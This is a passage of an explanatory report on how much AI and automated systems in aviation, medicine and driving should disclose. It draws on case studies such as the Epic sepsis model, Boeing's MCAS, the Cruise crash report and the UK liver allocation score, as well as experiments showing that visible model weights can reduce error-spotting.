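# How much should AI reveal about its decisions in safety-critical systems?

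## What does it mean for an AI system to explain its decisions, and who is asking?

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a hospital ventilator or a car's brakes, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Engineers now build artificial intelligence (AI) into such systems, or use it to advise the people who run them. AI software can suggest where an airliner with a failed engine should land, estimate whether a patient is ready to breathe without a machine, or detect a pedestrian in front of a driverless car. Regulators, professionals and the public want to know how this software reaches its results. If it reveals too little, an unfair or faulty decision can go unnoticed and nobody can answer for it. But a pilot with two minutes to choose a runway cannot read ten pages of reasons, and some engineers believe that models people can understand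 will perform worse than opaque ones.

### Transparency, explainability and interpretable models

Researchers in this field do not share a vocabulary. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds none that applies universally. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, ties transparency to "what happened" in a system, explainability to "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability to "why". Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, a University of York guide, uses "interpretability" for nearly the whole subject.

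Transparency, in the broad sense, is the degree to which information about a system, its data, its limits and its decisions is available to those who need it. *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), by the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, and its American and Canadian counterparts, defines it similarly and treats explainability as one part of it. Explainability is a system's capacity to give people understandable information on how it produces its results. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union's aviation regulator, adds that the detail and timing of this information must suit the person receiving it. The term "interpretable model" is more specific and means a model simple enough in form for a person to follow how its inputs lead to its output.

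A system can have one of these without the others. Since 2018 the United Kingdom has allocated livers from deceased donors with the Transplant Benefit Score, a formula that combines seven facts about the donor with facts about the patient. The formula is public and a statistician can work through it, but Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, learned only by accident that the score existed, and then struggled to understand it. Her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of it, according to a *Financial Times* investigation described in AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Publishing a formula does not meet the stricter test in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), which requires that patients and clinicians be able to understand clearly the basis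 for a decision.

A system can also provide some explainability with very little transparency. Nobody can read a large neural network line by line, but a separate program can produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of one of the network's outputs made after the fact. A manufacturer could supply these explanations for every decision and still disclose nothing about the training data or the known failures.

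### Why learned models are hard to inspect

Engineers of conventional aircraft software write down what the system must do, break that down into more precise requirements, write a design and then code, and test the parts as they put them together. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, contrast this life cycle with that of machine learning. With conventional software, an inspector who wants to know why a warning sounds can trace the line of code back to the requirement behind it.

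With machine learning, developers collect examples, train a model on them, measure its errors (such as the number of false alarms in a set of X-rays) and adjust until they are satisfied with its performance. Nobody writes down the rule that separates a tumour from a shadow. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a primer from the British defence ministry's laboratory, points out that training data partly replaces written requirements. For example, labelling a picture "cat" amounts to an instruction that similar pictures are cats. The path from what the customer wanted to what the model does is therefore much less precise, and the pieces of evidence collected along it are harder to connect.

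Looking inside the model does not help much either. An inspector can see every number in it and still not know what it responds to, because the features it learned in training may not be the ones a person would use. McDermid and colleagues give the example of image classifiers that go wrong when someone adds too little noise to a picture for a human to notice.

### The main forms of explanation

One way to avoid the problem is to choose an interpretable model. In a linear regression, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each weight gives the change in output for a one-unit change in that input. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions. But even a simple model can be hard to interpret when it has many inputs. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built an airport-ranking tool for pilots that used a hand-tuned weighted sum and no machine learning.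 By their own account, it had so many criteria that it was still hard to tell exactly what moved an airport up or down the list.

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. One method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a single case, runs the complex model on them, and fits a simple model to the results. It assumes that a simple model can mimic the complex one for cases close to the original. Other methods use Shapley values from game theory, which treat the inputs as players and the prediction as their joint winnings. Each input's score is an average of what it adds to every possible group of the other inputs. Thirty inputs can form more than a billion groups, so in practice programs estimate the scores.

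McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. The networks were about equally accurate, at 86.5% for a convolutional network and 87.1% for the other. An attribution method then showed that the convolutional network gave almost no importance to age and gender and a good deal to things a clinician would look at, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The other network gave age and gender more importance. That doesn't prove it was the more biased of the two, since a model that ignores gender can still treat women worse, but a regulator could ask the developer about this difference, which the accuracy figures didn't reveal.

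For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map. A program calculates how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, and colours the influential pixels brightly. A radiologist can then check whether the bright patch is on the lesion or on an irrelevant mark in the corner. The map shows her which parts of the image mattered, but she has to guess how the model used them.

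A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the system's output. For a hospital patient, this might be the change in condition or treatment that would allow discharge. The change should be as small as possible, because a patient learns nothing useful from hearing that a completely different patient could go home.

A confidence figure, such as a 90% probability that a scan contains a tumour, does not explain a result, but it helps the reader decide how much to rely on it. EASA expects developers to provide some indication of this kind. The figures are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that results marked 90% are correct about nine times in ten. Zhang and colleagues note that good calibration is often difficult to achieve, and that models can be wrong with high confidence.

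The newest form of explanation is an account in ordinary prose from a language model. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes a cockpit assistant that lists diversion options in order of priority and answers typed questions, such as how long the fuel will last. All three professional pilots who tried it in a simulator singled out its ability to assess nearby airports. In a test from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), the model Claude Fable 5.1 played flight engineer to a scripted captain who was in no hurry to land. When warning lights for the fuel pumps began to blink, the model described the state of the aircraft in terms the captain could act on. It reported 5,000 pounds of usable fuel and a burn of 220 pounds a minute, which is enough for about 23 minutes of flying, and recommended beginning the approach immediately.

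Prose explanations like this are the easiest to read, but they may not be faithful, meaning they may not accurately reflect what produced the output. The other post-hoc methods share this weakness to varying degrees.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why this patient's score was low or why this airport came first tonight. A global explanation covers how the model behaves in general, such as how heavily it counts crosswind across all flights. McDermid and colleagues report that local methods are far more common for complex models. Someone could read a hundred sensible local explanations and still miss a general fault in the model, while a good global explanation may not help a person who is disputing a single result.

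### One diversion, five audiences

Suppose an airliner climbing out of Geneva for London loses an engine. The crew can turn back, but Geneva is surrounded by mountains and there is a fair amount of crosswind on the runway. A tablet in the cockpit proposes Paris Charles de Gaulle instead. Zhang and colleagues put this case to pilots in a simulator, and prototypes of such an assistant exist. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues, describes one from the German Aerospace Center that evaluates 16 categories of information, from weather to passenger handling, and shows the crew the three best airports. Without such help, a crew gathers the same facts from separate sources, which can take up to 20 minutes. In that time, an aircraft at cruising speed covers about 280 kilometres and may fly past the best airport.

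The developer of the assistant wants to know where it goes wrong. Does the ranking give crosswind enough weight once an engine has failed? Are the proposals poor in some region or for some kind of failure? These are mostly global questions, though the developer also needs to examine a few odd cases individually. The developer has months for this work and the expertise to understand almost any explanation.

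A certifier, the official who decides whether the assistant may fly, also works before the system enters service and can spend weeks on a file. She must judge whether the assistant will stay within its limits in all the conditions its maker has specified, including conditions that were never tested in flight. She needs to see how the developers chose their data as well as how the finished model behaves.

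The end user is the person who uses the system in operation, here the pilot. McDermid and colleagues call pilots and clinicians "expert users" and keep "end user" for people such as car drivers, but aviation regulators do not make that distinction. Of the 32 professional pilots in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 17 asked what exactly the system had taken into account, for example whether the figure for fuel at the destination included the final reserve, or whether the stopping distance allowed for the failure that had just occurred. Four wondered how it weighted the criteria, and three wondered why it had made a certain recommendation. Researchers, however, tend to assume that end users want to know how the model works.

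The time available to the pilots varied. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, they tended to check little beyond the nearest airport. After the engine failure, they compared several options. When their destination closed about an hour before landing, they felt no time pressure and compared options at length. The same pilot may therefore have anywhere from a few seconds to a quarter of an hour for an explanation, depending on the flight.

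Passengers are the affected people. They can't see the system's display, have no say in the decision, and can only ask about it afterwards. They might ask why they are in Paris, or the heart patient's family might ask why the crew chose Casablanca over Faro. They can take as long as they like over the answer but have no training to help them understand it. EASA's list of those who need explanations includes developers, certifiers, crews, maintenance staff and investigators, but not passengers. A similar omission would be hard to defend in medicine, and the MHRA's list includes patients.

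Accident investigators have months to work after the event, but they can't ask the crew to repeat the flight. They want to know exactly what data the assistant had, what it displayed, and what the pilots did next. No explanation method can supply this sequence unless someone arranged beforehand to record it. Insurers and courts may later want much of the same material to settle who pays.

### Assurance and the safety case

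The certifier's work is part of assurance, which means gathering and organising evidence that justifies confidence in a system. Some of that evidence concerns the development process, such as how the developers checked their data labels, and some concerns the product, mainly test results. For a large system, the developers arrange this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The diversion assistant's safety case might include the claim that the assistant never proposes a runway too short for the aircraft in its current condition, along with the tests and analyses that support that claim.

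Dstl says developers must also look for evidence against their own system, and that a team that finds none probably hasn't looked hard enough. The amount of evidence needed depends on how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, how many copies of the system will run, and for how many years. Ward regards interpretability as one way to provide assurance. McDermid and colleagues expect assurance to rely more on explanations over time, because they doubt that learned models will ever be checked as rigorously as conventional software.

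### What more explanation costs

Deciding how much a system should reveal involves two trade-offs. The first is between detail and the reader's capacity to take it in. Reading an explanation adds to cognitive load, the mental effort of processing information while doing a task, and a pilot with a failed engine has little attention to spare. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 30 of the 32 pilots valued having so much information in one place, but six criticised the full table as overwhelming. One complained that he had no use for a visibility reading of 10,000 metres or more, because it only confirmed that nothing was wrong. Showing too little is also a problem, because a pilot who sees only an airport's name can't tell whether the system has missed something.

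The other trade-off, between explainability and performance, is more contested. McDermid and colleagues think interpretable models are less powerful than many alternatives and might not perform well enough, though they acknowledge that others would allow only interpretable models for critical decisions. NIST warns only that organisations might have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Where they do have to choose, much depends on who needs the explanation. McDermid and colleagues doubt that the driver of a highly automated car could use one on the road, and in that case they would consider a more powerful model, provided that investigators could still examine its decisions after a crash.

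## What goes wrong when an AI system reveals too little?

People who lack information about a system can be harmed in several ways. The system may be unfair, treating one group worse than another without good reason, and the people who lose out can't object to something they don't know about. It may make errors, perhaps affecting everyone equally, that the people who rely on it can't detect. And those responsible for a harm may not have to answer for it, because the people who could hold them to account lack the facts.

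The remedies differ too. Someone who suspects unfairness needs to know how the system treats people like her compared with everyone else. A hospital worried about errors needs test results, and a regulator needs a truthful report of what happened. An explanation of how a model reached a particular output can help, but it does not replace any of these.

### Patients and the UK liver score

Before 2018, the United Kingdom offered donated livers to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre gave priority to the patients it estimated to be most in need. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the Transplant Benefit Score replaced this arrangement for most patients. The score combines two statistical models built from national registry data, one of how long patients survive on the waiting list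 and one of how long they survive after a transplant. Roughly speaking, it estimates how much extra life a particular patient would gain from a particular liver, and the patient who would gain most is offered it first.

But the score counts only the first five years. AI Snake Oil's analysis identifies this limit as a main reason younger patients do badly. Take a 30-year-old who would live three more years without a transplant and forty with one, and a 65-year-old who would live one year without and twelve with. The younger patient would gain 37 years and the older one 11. If the calculation stops at five years, the younger patient gains only two years (five minus three) and the older one gains four, so the older patient gets the liver. The real calculation uses probabilities of survival rather than fixed dates, but the limit has the same effect.

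Once the score came into use, livers shifted from younger patients to older ones. That alone doesn't make the score unfair. Deaths on the waiting list fell, at least in the short term, and death rates evened out across the age range. A health service could defend this result if it wants to prevent as many deaths as possible over the next few years. Defending it would be much harder if the aim is to save as many years of life as possible, because the score ignores most of the years a young patient would gain.

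Publishing the formula did little for Sarah Meredith, the patient who learned of the score by accident, or for her doctors. Even a statistician reading the formula line by line might have missed the problem. A reader looking for age bias would check how much weight the formula gives to age, but the problem lies in the five-year limit, which applies to everyone and looks neutral. To see its effect, someone has to calculate scores for many patients of different ages and compare them. Researchers eventually did this kind of modelling with data on people Edinburgh's transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023, because younger patients and some clinicians found the role of age hard to understand.

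An explanation of Meredith's own score probably would not have revealed the problem either. It might have listed her age and blood results, but not the decision to stop counting at five years. It would have been more useful if, before the scheme began, the transplant service had published a comparison of results by age group and explained in plain language that the five-year limit was a choice. The service could still have kept the score as it was, but patients and doctors could have argued about the limit before it affected anyone's place in the queue.

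### Hospitals and the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to detect it as early as they can. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which also sells a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version.

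Epic's information sheet listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for that version. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

The University of Michigan's health system had licensed the model, but nobody independent of Epic had checked these figures. Healthcare Innovation reports that Karandeep Singh, who chaired the health system's committee on machine learning, had become curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools worked or performed. He, Andrew Wong and other colleagues ran their own test on 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*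 (2021).

The model's AUROC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Patients it flagged had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

These figures don't show how many patients came to harm. Clinicians gave antibiotics in time to 60% of the patients the model missed. Roughly 680 others got neither an alert nor timely treatment, but they might have fared no better in a hospital without the model. The study does show that staff had to deal with many false alarms from a tool that added little to their own judgement. The model caught only 183 patients whose antibiotics were late or missing, which is 7% of those with sepsis.

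Epic disputed the conclusions. A spokesperson said that the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated it with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. The company also objected that Michigan had set a low threshold for alerts, which might account for some of the false alarms. But the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and a low threshold should have made the model miss fewer cases.

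In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap to the two sides' different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms. But the definition matters to a buyer, because a model that detects sepsis only after a doctor has begun to treat it is of little use as a warning.

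The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a second Michigan study, which tested how the model's accuracy depended on when it made its predictions. Researchers took the scores the model had already given to 77,000 adult patients and left out the later ones in stages. With predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered.

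In this case, more information about the model would have helped. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which is built on a weighted sum of its inputs, and those inputs included antibiotics. A sepsis specialist who saw this next to Epic's definition of onset could have guessed what might go wrong. The model was simple enough for a person to follow, so the obstacle was commercial secrecy rather than technical complexity. But the specialist could not have worked out from a list of inputs how far performance would fall at Michigan. To find that out, the hospital had to test the model on its own patients, which it could do without understanding how the model worked.

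Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a large collection of small decision trees that is harder to interpret than a weighted sum. Each hospital can adjust it using its own past patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outside researchers found.

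False alarms remain common. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising in the next 12 hours. Catching 60% of cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's settings could miss many cases or raise many more false alarms. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

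A model's reported performance also depends on how it is measured. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when calculated from each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, as most evaluations do, but 0.62 when every prediction was counted separately. A hospital that sees only the first number would expect much more reliable alerts than it will get.

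The US government introduced disclosure rules for such tools but is now withdrawing them. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on, its known limits and how well it performs. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) issued a rule that ends the requirement on 28 December and also cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the change was meant to relieve developers of regulatory burdens.

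Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the dispute. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers had always been hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams, not clinicians at the bedside. Many of these tools also fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices.

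The Michigan case supports the objectors' view of who reads disclosures, since the chair of a hospital committee decided to look into the model. But it also shows the limits of the disclosures they defend, because the 31 facts come from the developer, and Epic's information sheet already contained a performance figure that did not hold up. A hospital still has to test the claims that disclosure gives it.

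### Pilots and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered passenger service in 2017, had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS followed rules written by engineers and used no machine learning. Any difficulty in understanding it came from what Boeing chose to tell people.

Boeing describes MCAS as a flight control law that improves handling and reduces the aircraft's tendency to pitch up when its angle of attack, the angle between its nose and the oncoming air, is high. When a sensor reported a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. AVweb's *Even Boeing Test Pilots Lacked Details About MCAS* reports that the stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, in repeated bursts, and could reach the full nose-down position. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors,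 so a false high reading from that sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly even when the aircraft was flying normally.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then sent airlines directives about the plane's MCAS system. According to HeraldNet, these directives led American pilots' unions and training departments to realize that none of the documentation for the MAX explained MCAS. Some of Boeing's own test pilots also lacked details of how it worked.

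Boeing held that MCAS was too minor to mention in the manuals and required no extra training. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told employees it was "simply untrue" that the company had intentionally withheld information from customers, KING 5 reported. But NWPB's *FAA Chief* (2019) reports that Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, told Congress that his first reaction as a pilot on hearing about MCAS was that there should have been more information.

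The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, is much harsher. It blames Boeing engineers' faulty technical assumptions, Boeing management's lack of transparency and the FAA's grossly insufficient oversight. It describes a plan to downplay MCAS and the removal of references to it. It also says that Boeing rejected a cockpit light for the system and that the project's chief engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

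There is only weak evidence that Boeing omitted MCAS because it feared giving pilots too much information. Some press reports in 2018 gave that explanation, but it came from an unnamed official, and the company itself said it left MCAS out because the system was unimportant. If the reports were right, the case would illustrate the danger of revealing too much as well as the danger of revealing too little. Boeing also had a commercial motive, since it had designed the MAX so that pilots of earlier 737s would not need simulator training, and a prominent new system would have put that at risk.

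Pilots read manuals on the ground, so a page about MCAS would have taken a few minutes to read and would not have distracted them in an emergency. Several pilots told Fortune (2019) that it is easy to become desensitised when there is too much information in the cockpit, but they were talking about warnings during a flight.

A crew that knew about MCAS would have had a better chance of recognising why the nose kept dropping and of switching off the electric trim that moved the stabiliser. But information in a bulletin was not enough to make the aircraft safe. Airlines had received the directives by the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, and it still crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people. The design still let one faulty sensor trigger a dive, and the committee found that Boeing had made faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond.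 The manual should have told pilots about MCAS, but better engineering and more realistic tests with ordinary crews would have done more for safety.

Accountability also failed. Boeing had known since 2017 of a problem with the alert that tells MAX crews when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, but it did not inform airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash. Southwest Airlines told Fortune that its pilots would rely on other, more critical alerts in a similar emergency, so a working alert might not have saved the flight. But regulators and customers could not question Boeing about the problem because they did not know it existed.

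### Regulators and the Cruise robotaxi

Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran her over and stopped. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the vehicle's detection system did not register that she was underneath, and the vehicle then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

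Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. At a videoconference the next morning, Cruise employees gave a spoken summary that left out the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical difficulties prevented the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon the company filed a written report, which had to cover events before, during and after the crash but also left out the dragging. Cruise gave the regulator a copy of the video the same day but did not correct the written account, even in a further report ten days after the crash.

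The regulator, NHTSA, says it discovered the missing details after viewing footage it had requested from Cruise. It could do this only because the vehicle's cameras had recorded the crash. California's motor vehicle department revoked Cruise's licence, and the company suspended driverless operations across the country. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Fortune (2024) reports.

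The financial penalties were small by comparison. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also had to submit a plan for better reporting, meet the regulator every quarter, and provide data on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. It had already amended four other crash reports to add detail. In November 2024 it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation. The employees responsible no longer work at Cruise. Under a three-year agreement, prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the terms.

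If Cruise had reported honestly, the regulator would have known at once that every other car in the fleet might have the same fault, although the pedestrian had already been injured by then. Cruise's engineers were responsible for finding the fault through testing, for example with a dummy under the vehicle, and an explanation of the detection model might have helped them correct it. The regulator needed only one truthful sentence about what the car did after it stopped, and no explanation method could have supplied that sentence if the company preferred to leave it out.

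### The public and Medicare's AI trial

In a 2026 case these roles were reversed, and the government told the public nothing about failures it knew of. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and a portal for healthcare providers that was not ready at launch. Nonalgorithmic reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit and released them in October.

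In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The clinicians therefore overturned well over half of the AI's decisions not to approve. Part of the vendors' pay comes from the savings on denied treatment, which gives them a reason to err toward denial. The records don't show how many patients became sicker while they waited.

An explanation of a single refusal might help one patient to appeal, but she could not have learned from it that reviewers were reversing most such refusals, or that the vendor stood to gain from them. Finding the reversal rate requires comparing the AI's decisions with the clinicians' over many cases, and finding the vendor's incentive requires seeing the terms of its pay. Someone has to keep those records and let outsiders see them.

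## When does more information make people worse at spotting errors?

A regulator can compare thousands of decisions, but a pilot or clinician usually has one recommendation on a screen and must decide quickly whether it is wrong. Seeing how the system reached its recommendation helped people catch mistakes in some experiments, but in others, people who saw more of the system's workings caught fewer.

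### The apartment experiments

The most careful evidence of harm comes from a task that posed no safety risk. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. They ran four pre-registered experiments, recording their hypotheses for each before collecting the data.

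The model was a linear regression with two versions, one using two facts about the apartment (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) and the other using eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only a box labelled "model" and arrows showing which facts went into it. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment. The two versions also gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the test apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from what the screen showed about the model.

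The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model at all. They practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each of these, the participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. For the ten ordinary apartments in the test, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report these averages:

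| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight facts, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two facts, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
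| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two weights were the best at anticipating the model's predictions, and people who saw eight were the worst, so for them the extra information did not even serve its most basic purpose of making the model easier to anticipate. Understanding the model better also didn't lead people to follow it more closely, although the researchers had predicted it would. Following it more closely would have improved participants' estimates on these ten apartments, because the model's predictions were more accurate than their own.

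The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake. The two-fact model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. This works well enough for ordinary homes, but the final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1,516,000, which the screen showed as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the price would have been $816,000. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no sale price to compare with, but they were confident that two extra bathrooms in such a small home were not worth $700,000.

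Participants who saw the two weights put its price at $1.48 million on average, almost exactly what the model predicted. The other groups with a model averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. With the two-fact and eight-fact versions combined, people who could see the weights stayed significantly closer to the wrong prediction than people who couldn't. All the groups with a model did worse here than the group without one, which gave lower prices.

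The other unusual apartment was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom unit that had sold for $649,000, while the models predicted $1.1 million or $1.2 million. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates departed from the model's, although people who saw the weights gave less accurate final estimates. This comparison is less well controlled, because this was the only apartment for which the two versions of the model gave different predictions.

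A second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were similar. Participants who saw the two weights valued the three-bathroom apartment at $146,000 on average, compared with the model's $150,000. The other groups' averages were between $122,000 and $136,000.

In the third experiment, however, people who saw the model's weights were no longer worse at correcting it on either unusual apartment. The 1,000 participants in this experiment priced all twelve apartments on their own before they learned anything about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates.

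The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, tested whether a warning would help. For the unusual apartments, half the participants saw a message in red saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was odd and that they should take this into account. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices. Participants who got the warning departed further from the model's prices, and seeing the weights made no significant difference for them.

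### Is information overload the cause?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues write that the harm was "seemingly" caused by information overload. They use the term narrowly, to mean that a crowded display draws the eye away from things that matter. They explicitly distinguish this from a shortage of working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about.

They also considered a rival explanation, that people anchor on a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, participants could see their own guess at the model's prediction when they gave their final price. Those who were shown the two weights could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million, so their guesses were high and might have pulled up their final prices. Those who weren't shown the weights tended to guess lower, apparently because they wrongly assumed that the model would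 allow for the strange layout. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the harm persisted, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation.

Overload doesn't fully explain the results either. If it did, people who saw eight weights should have had the most trouble with the three-bathroom apartment, but people who saw only two stayed closest to the wrong price. The fourth experiment can't settle this because it used only the two-fact model.

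A short, sensible-looking formula may also reassure people, so they stop looking for problems. In the first experiment, people who saw the two weights reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the eight-fact model and no weights, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This difference did not appear in the second experiment, so the evidence for this idea is weak. But the red warning showed people exactly where to look, so it would have helped with misplaced confidence as much as with a crowded screen. The researchers didn't track eye movements or ask participants to think aloud, which might have distinguished the two explanations.

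The broader theory of overload does involve working memory. In outline, a person checking a recommendation has to form a view of the case and compare it with the system's proposal. An explanation also requires her to follow the system's reasoning. By a common estimate, working memory holds only about four items, far fewer than eight facts with eight weights, so she has to leave something out. Because the weights are on the screen and look important, she may concentrate on them and only glance at an odd fact about the case.

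People can also mistake checking the reasoning for checking the answer, which makes the problem worse. A participant who checked that three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to $1,050,000 would have found no error in the arithmetic, because the mistake was in using that formula for that apartment. The explanation was completely faithful, since the weights on the screen were the ones that produced the price, but it gave her no reason to doubt the result.

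Time pressure should make the problem worse, because a hurried reader has to skip more, but the apartment experiments didn't vary it. In the simulator study by Zhang and colleagues, pilots with a heart-attack patient on board tended to check little beyond the nearest airport, which suggests they wouldn't have read a long explanation. This doesn't show whether an explanation would mislead a pilot in that position or whether the pilot would just ignore it.

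The visible weights were useful to the researchers themselves, who saw that the model put an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms and designed apartments that it would misjudge. A developer or certifier with a few hours could do the same with a medical or aviation model. The participants saw the same weights, but they had to price one apartment after another, and nobody had asked them to look for flaws in the formula.

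These results may not apply directly to a cockpit, because the participants were members of the public doing a short task for a dollar or two, with no training in property valuation and nothing at stake. A surgeon or an air traffic controller might spot an odd case at once, however many numbers surrounded it.

### Operators of unmanned vehicles

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have mostly found that transparency helps. Many of them use a model developed by Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army's research laboratory. The model is based on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In it, a transparent system gives information at three corresponding levels: its current or proposed action, the reasons for that action, and the predicted outcome, including how uncertain the prediction is.

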